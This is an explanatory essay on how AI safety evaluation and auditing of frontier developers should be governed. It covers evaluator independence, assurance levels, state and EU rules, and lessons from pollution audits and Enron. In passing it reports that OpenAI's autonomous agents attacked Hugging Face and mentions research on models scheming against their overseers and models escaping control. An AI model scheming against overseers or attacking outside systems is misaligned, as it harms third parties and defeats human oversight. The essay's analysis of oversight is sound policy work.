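# Rules for AI safety work itself: how evaluators are chosen, how their methods are checked, and who answers for failures

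## What safety work is, who does it, and why it needs rules

AI safety work is the testing, monitoring, reviewing and reporting that people do to establish or improve the safety and security of AI systems. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best current level of capability, and the practices of their developers. The result is usually a document, such as a set of test results, a recommendation to executives on whether to release a model, or a risk report. A risk report combines test results with facts about how a company uses and guards its models, and gives an overall judgment of how dangerous the arrangement is. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against human intentions.

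"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, including theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves). It can also mean protecting the public from serious harms that AI could cause. The British government used the second sense in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's concerns include chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes as the country's technical authority on cyber security, handles attacks on computer systems, including AI. The same rules suit both kinds of work, because a customer is no better able to check that a developer's weights are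 safe from theft than to check that its model won't help someone poison people.

### From a test to a claim

A developer might announce that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, uses nearly the same sentence as an example of a safety claim. To reach that conclusion, a team starts with a risk model, which is an account of the steps an attacker would have to take and where an attacker without help would get stuck. The team writes questions about those steps, puts them to the model, and has experts or a second AI model score the answers. If the scores look worrying, the team moves to slower methods. Biologists probe the model by hand, or the team runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. According to the AI Security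 Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the automated tests take a few days and the most thorough tests take several weeks.

Then somebody has to decide what the scores mean, including how much help counts as "meaningful" and whether the questions captured the real obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A model can also score badly because the testers did not know how to get its best work out of it. The final sentence depends on a series of such choices, and most of the people who rely on it will not see them.

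Those people include users, policymakers, investors and insurers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A hospital deciding whether to buy access to the model and an official deciding whether the government should step in both need to know if the claim is sound, but neither can rerun the tests.

### The four groups that do the work

The developer's own staff normally run the first tests of a model. They know the system best and have the fullest access to it, but the developer pays their salaries. They usually work under a safety framework, a published statement of which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The staff typically first measure whether the model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, test whether its safeguards are strong enough.

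Non-profit evaluators form a second group. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded mainly by donations, with a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of the free model access they provide. Its funding was once small, but in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people overseeing them, also started under a non-profit sponsor, but in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It charges market rates for its evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out fees that depend on the result.

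Apollo therefore now resembles the commercial assurance firms, which evaluate AI for paying clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) identifies many such firms, including Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor. The largest known commitment is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier models, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026).

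The fourth group is government institutes, which taxpayers fund. The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading systems before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Several of these groups may test the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both governments' institutes, METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

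Outside evaluators have mostly worked on developers' terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers either invite or hire evaluators, and in both cases largely control what they test and what the public learns. The contracts are typically private. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users.

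That began to change in the autumn of 2026, when developers promised embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic started with a team from METR. OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo, Transluce (another non-profit) and the company Goodfire. The extent of the evaluators' access is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Nearly all of this is voluntary, although Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

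### Who is checking, and what

Quality inspectors in other industries sort checks by who makes them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own work. A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in the relationship, such as a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party check comes from someone outside that relationship. AI developers use "third-party" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum applies "third-party assessment" even to specialists whom a developer brings in because its own team lacks the staff or expertise. These specialists may do excellent work, but they are extending the developer's own testing, so an outside name on the document doesn't necessarily mean that anyone set out to challenge the developer's conclusion.

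An evaluation also differs from an audit. An evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. To evaluate the model in the bioweapon example, a team asks it for help and scores the answers. An auditor would check whether the developer's tests could support its claim, whether staff ran them as described, and what the company did about any bad results.

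An early METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stated that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. By 2025 its work was closer to an audit. To review a risk report by Anthropic, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first real audits of a frontier developer.

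### Auditability, independence and accountability

Whether an outsider should believe the bioweapon claim depends on three properties of the work behind it.

*Auditability* means that the record lets a qualified outsider check how the testers reached their conclusion. It needs to include the model version tested, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, the number of attempts, and which runs were discarded. It also needs to include the reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion "cannot meaningfully help".

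*Independence* is an evaluator's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from anyone with a stake in the result. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets minimum standards for independence. Under these standards, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

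*Accountability* means that an identified person or body must explain the work to someone who can impose consequences. If a safety claim turns out to be false, a board, regulator or court can demand reasons from the person responsible and then dismiss, fine or bar them.

A developer's safety work can easily be auditable, independent or accountable without being the other two. For example, a company's staff might log every prompt, score and discarded run, so that a visiting biologist could retrace the whole argument in a week. That work would be auditable, but it wouldn't be independent if the staff reported to an executive who wanted to launch soon, or accountable if nobody in particular had to answer for mistakes.

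An evaluator can be independent without its work being fully auditable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. METR takes no money from Anthropic and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but the public has to take much of its reasoning on trust.

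Some readers may also be able to audit an assessment more fully than others. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it will be able to follow arguments that a customer reading the public report cannot. OpenAI can request redactions in that report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

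Accountability is not enough on its own. An executive might personally sign the bioweapon claim, knowing they will lose their job if it proves wrong, but also have chosen the testers, who kept poor notes. The board can punish a failure but will struggle to find out whether the cause was carelessness or bad luck. Less obviously, accountability can reduce an evaluator's independence if the only party able to punish it is the developer, by refusing access to the next model.

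### Why skill and good faith are not enough

Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them run tests, but a much weaker reason for others to take the results on their word. One might argue for trusting developers because the people doing this work are able and mostly honest, and because nobody understands the models better than the companies that build them. A White House official made the point about expertise to Curi.

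A developer might report that its model failed every time testers asked it to solve one crucial step in making a weapon. If the testers made 100 independent attempts, a model with a true success rate above about 3% would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing them all. If they made only ten, the true success rate would have to be above about 26% for the chance to be that low. The published sentence could be identical in both cases, but the difference matters because a real attacker can keep trying.

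Publishing everything would close this gap, but some of the evidence is dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate and conclude that outside experts should see the evidence and report on it. Several of these researchers work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But without that outside review, readers can't tell whether a company blacked out a paragraph to keep a weapons recipe from the public or to spare itself embarrassment.

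The developer, meanwhile, gains from a favourable claim because it can release its product sooner and sell it to more cautious customers. This can affect the result even if no one lies, since a team close to a deadline may scrutinise a test that went badly but accept one that went well. Brundage and colleagues also point to groupthink and to pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that relied heavily on self-certification. Bringing in an outsider doesn't by itself remove the problem. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues treat those collapses as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

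Safety testers get less feedback than people in many other trades to show them that their methods are poor. If they wrongly claim that a model can't help someone build a bioweapon, the error may go unnoticed for years, because few people try to build one, and until someone succeeds, a false claim looks the same as a true one. Even after an attack, investigators might never learn that a model had helped.

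Harm may also arise where nobody is looking for it. After OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and stood to gain from deeper access, but a test just before release does come too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company or during its own testing.

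There is some evidence that outside review helps. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American institutes has turned up problems that developers then fixed. These are only the known successes, and they don't show how much the institutes missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is perhaps stronger evidence, because METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A customer or an official could hardly have tested that doubt from the public report alone.

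## Deciding what outsiders must check, and how often

If a law only required developers to get an outside audit, a company could comply by hiring a competent firm to check its safest product once, against promises the company wrote itself. The law also has to specify which developers it covers, what the auditor examines, by which criteria, how deeply, and what triggers another audit.

### Which developers to cover

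American legislators have mostly used computing power and revenue to decide which developers their rules cover. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

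Officials can check both figures fairly easily, but neither measures danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that models now get more of their ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from the computing power they use while working on an answer. Both statutes count reinforcement learning but ignore the computing power used while answering. A small company might also train a specialised biology model that was dangerous but far below both limits. Brundage and colleagues prefer a definition that covers systems whose general performance is less than a year behind the best. It follows ability more closely, but companies would find it harder to predict whether it applied to them, and it would miss the biology model too. Whichever threshold legislators choose, somebody needs the power to change it later.

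Kalkar and colleagues would start from how people use a system when deciding what needs an independent check. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need one. Their criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether existing oversight can assess the system. This approach suits employers, hospitals and other organisations that adopt AI. It helps less with the theft of an unreleased model's weights, because there is no use to classify yet.

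### A model, a product or the whole company

Auditors can correctly find that a developer's public chatbot gives no useful help with a biological weapon and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The company may run another version with weaker safeguards for a particular customer, or change a filter after the auditors leave. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when software combines many harmless-looking answers into one long task. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors tested.

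They conclude that auditors should look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters partly because unexplained chip use could reveal an undisclosed training run.

Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply to something much narrower, a defined service or decision process with a stated version, purpose and set of users. A favourable finding shouldn't carry over to a new setting, still less to the developer as a whole. Each proposal suits a different reader. A hospital choosing a triage tool learns little from a favourable report on the developer's security, but that report is more useful than a test of the tool to an official worried about stolen weights. A mandate against catastrophic misuse has to cover the company, however, because theft and internal use happen outside any product.

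### Which criteria to apply

The easiest criteria to use are the ones a developer has already published in its safety framework, because legislators don't have to write technical standards and an auditor only has to check whether the developer followed the framework.

Companies have promised little that an auditor could check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which are too vague for an auditor to establish that a company broke its commitment. The benchmark was demanding, and the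 scores measure written commitments rather than practice. Still, a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall.

California, New York and Illinois allow fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. These laws also require frameworks to cover certain topics, which can reduce that incentive, but a company can address every required topic without committing itself to much.

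Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in accounting but not yet in AI auditing. Until it does, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

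### How deeply to look: the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit supports.

Level 1, limited assurance, examines one system over a few weeks or months. Auditors test several versions of the model, switch safety filters on and off, read some internal documents and interview key staff. They largely trust what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between policy and documentation. They will miss abilities that take great skill to elicit, everyday practice that differs from the documents, and anything the company deliberately hides. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call such work an audit.

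At Level 2, moderate assurance, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. They review samples of training and testing logs and records of past incidents and decisions, and they speak with staff from across the company. They repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. In the bioweapon example, Level 1 auditors would ask the model their own questions, while Level 2 auditors could also discover that the developer had reported only its most reassuring runs. Level 2 auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

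Level 3, high assurance, takes years. Auditors may examine any system or decision, have full access to the models, and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They should catch most concealment and corner-cutting. They assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so they might miss tampered hardware or collusion between several parties. Embedded assessments are a step toward Level 3, which also includes continuous access to internal messages about safety. OpenAI's assessors reportedly lacked that access.

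At Level 4, very high assurance, auditors start by assuming that the company may be cheating and has plenty of money to do it. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect sites unannounced, check tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control here, and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic algorithm. The second possibility is no longer remote, since in December 2026 the White House had to address recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, which it said posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

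Levels 3 and 4 might each cost several million dollars a year. All these prices are rough estimates, and the people who made them expect large errors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 4 infeasible and Level 3 very difficult at best. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A mandate should specify the level of assurance an audit must provide. Otherwise, a developer can buy the cheapest audit, and customers may assume that the audit ruled out fraud.

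### What brings the auditor back

An annual audit is easy to schedule and enforce, but it goes out of date quickly. Suppose a developer makes an important change to its main model or safeguards every two months, and auditors examine the version in use on 1 January. From March to December, customers will be using versions the auditors never saw. A second audit in July would raise the covered time from two months to four. Checking every change would cover the whole year but take six audits, which would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million even at Level 1.

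Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a major release, training run or serious incident. Software would monitor the deployed product continuously. Each conclusion would apply only to a stated model version and settings, and would lapse when those changed.

Someone then has to decide which changes require a new check. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. If the developer decides alone, it can avoid a new check by calling a change minor. SB 315 avoids this problem by requiring audits annually, regardless of what has changed. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but no incident, however severe, triggers an audit before the next annual one.

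### The rules now in force or agreed

Only one of the three states with frontier AI laws requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

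| Rule | Covers | What is checked | Result goes to | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exemptions | EU AI Office, through a report due before the model goes on the market | Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information or access, order a recall, or fine up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
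| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | No outside check; the developer publishes its framework and summaries of its risk assessments | The public; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | No outside check; the developer publishes similar documents and states how far outside evaluators took part | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
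| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor checks each year whether the developer follows the act's safety rules, including its own framework | The public, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, all in redacted form | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An external auditor assesses whether internal controls work | An independent committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

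The European rule is the only one in the table that calls for outsiders to test models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following it comply with the AI Act, which CSET calls a strong incentive to sign. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions from outside testing: when a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and when the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to look hard for one. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

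SB 315 gives the auditor broad access, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and sign the result. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe enough, and a bad report does not stop a release. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer has broken its framework, but has no express right to the unredacted report. The maximum penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million for a first violation, about the price of a Level 2 audit.

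The accord is legally weaker but quicker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee. The companies later agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord morally binding. It could still matter for companies such as Meta, which had used outside assessors less consistently than Anthropic or OpenAI.

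Congress may go further, but none of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised version of the act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. California and Connecticut have passed schemes for approving evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire one.

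### How a mandate can be empty

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when organisations decide for themselves whether an audit rule applies. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers using certain automated hiring or promotion tools must get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

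The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the rule, a situation the researchers called "null compliance."

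Enforcement did little to settle the matter. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of their complaints never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

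The frontier AI laws will probably do better on coverage, because a company has less room to dispute whether its revenue exceeded $500 million than whether its software "substantially assists" a manager. SB 315 also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and the state to publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is missing and ask why. But a listed company's audit can still be meaningless if the company's framework contains no definite commitments.

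### The case for waiting

Critics can argue that the science is not yet mature enough for the law to require audits. The criteria are unsettled, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If many companies suddenly need audits, some audit firms will be tempted to rush out poor ones. The public might then be worse off than with no audits, because a certificate encourages people to rely on a system they would otherwise treat with caution.

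The other complaint is cost. A $300,000 audit would take 6% of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, which might abandon the product instead. But a $1 million audit would take at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold. SB 315 exempts smaller frontier developers from the framework and the audit, though they must still publish basic facts about their models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that grows past the threshold after 2028 gets another 90 days before its audit duty begins. These rules address most of the worry about small firms, but they don't require an audit of a small firm with a dangerous model.

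The scientific objection is harder to answer. Phasing in a duty gives evaluators time to hire people and improve their methods, but they have little reason to invest in either if the date is distant and legislators may drop it, as California's did. Much of an audit doesn't depend on mature science. An auditor can check today whether the company reported its tests honestly and followed its own release rules. It is much harder to judge whether a model that passed its tests will be safe in the world. A sensible mandate would require the first kind of work immediately and let auditors answer the harder question with "insufficient evidence", which Kalkar and colleagues think should count as a valid finding.

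### Catastrophes or everyday harm

The New York and Illinois acts focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves in separate conversations.

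Kalkar and colleagues object to building independent evaluation around such a narrow class of events, because less dramatic harms are already happening and are much more common. They also worry that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda, since the questions, methods and access arrangements then follow from how companies build models. Money and training would go into answering those questions, and a business that wanted to know how an AI tool affected its staff or customers would find few people able to tell it. The need they describe is real, though they work for organisations concerned with evaluating AI in use and would benefit from a broader remit.

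There is a good case for putting catastrophic risk first in outside checks. Applicants rejected by an unfair hiring tool can complain or sue, and investigators can learn from many similar cases. With a biological attack, the first clear evidence of failure might be the attack itself. Evaluators are also scarce, and regulators already cover some everyday uses. Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing or existing sector rules can sometimes be enough. They cite a survey in which respondents found independent verification most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse".

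That argument supports an order of priority, but it doesn't justify a permanent limit on what outsiders check. Brundage and colleagues themselves include addiction to AI and facilitation of self-harm among the risks that frontier auditors should cover. Legislators could give developers a company-wide duty on catastrophic risk and separately require organisations that use AI for consequential decisions to have those uses checked.

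The second duty would fail if only the developer had the necessary information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about the agency's own algorithmic system, and could not give state auditors complete and timely records. They propose requiring developers to share such information with whoever evaluates the deployed system. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models, but the three American state laws contain no similar duty.

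## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Once legislators have settled what outsiders must check, someone has to hire the outsiders. Today that is usually the developer under review.

Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators can still have reasons to please the developer. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm a fixed fee of $1 million a year, and the firm hopes to keep the client for another four years. A harsh report won't affect this year's fee, but it could lose the firm $4 million in later ones. Evaluators who charge nothing still need the developer to let them test its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this can put unspoken pressure on them to soften or avoid awkward findings.

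A developer can also get a biased result from honest evaluators, because competent people disagree about how much help with a weapon counts as "meaningful". Suppose each of three evaluators, working independently, has a 30% chance of clearing a borderline model. A developer assigned one of them at random would get a favourable report 30% of the time. If it could sound out all three and hire the most encouraging, it would get one about 66% of the time. Over the years, stricter evaluators would also lose business to lenient ones.

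### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Among plants that reported what they paid, the average price of an audit was about $480. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

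The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
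- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were largely fictional. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while back-checkers found 59% above it. A narrow band just below the limit contained 73% of the auditors' readings but only 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

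Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations at plants that hadn't chosen them. This suggests the old system's problem was mostly its incentives, since the researchers got better reports without finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

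Plants also polluted less when their auditors reported more truthfully. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the worst plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

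Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted its main features statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can decide who audits a company.

### What Gujarat can tell us about AI

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers argue that the changes depended on each other to work. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the work. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, which is some separate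 evidence for it, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second team can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may honestly reach different conclusions. Paying them to agree could be harmful, because a team that found a dangerous ability everyone else had missed would look inaccurate. An AI scheme might do better to reward evaluators for complete records and for conclusions that follow from their evidence.

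Random assignment would be harder too. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment drew on a market of 42 audit firms. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and once an administrator had excluded evaluators with conflicts or the wrong expertise, there might be one or two left for a given job. Auditors in Gujarat could also finish a visit in about a day, while an AI auditor may need months to learn how a company operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

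The plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator. In the year before the study, about a tenth of them had their utilities cut off at least once as a penalty. The accord has no legal penalties, so more truthful audits might not change what a developer does.

The experiment suggests that professional standards are not enough on their own. Gujarat's old rules already required accreditation, limited each team to 15 audits a year and banned auditors from consulting for the plants they audited, according to J-PAL. An audit firm also had to stop auditing a plant after three years. Under these rules, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor and pay for the result it wanted.

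### Credit ratings and Enron

Rich countries with experienced regulators have also made the mistake of letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid credit rating agencies to grade those securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and when the housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost much of their value.

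The agencies may have misjudged the housing market, as many others did, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money affected the grades. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with the business of issuing new ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of a company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that agencies would be paid upfront. This made it less attractive for issuers to collect several opinions and pay only for the most favorable, but issuers still chose the agency.

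Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a different kind of conflict of interest. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

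The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a public company's auditor from selling that company services such as bookkeeping, valuation, management work and the design of financial computer systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors. The company still chooses and pays its own auditor, but this committee must make those decisions rather than the executives. Congress rejected compulsory rotation of audit firms, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it.

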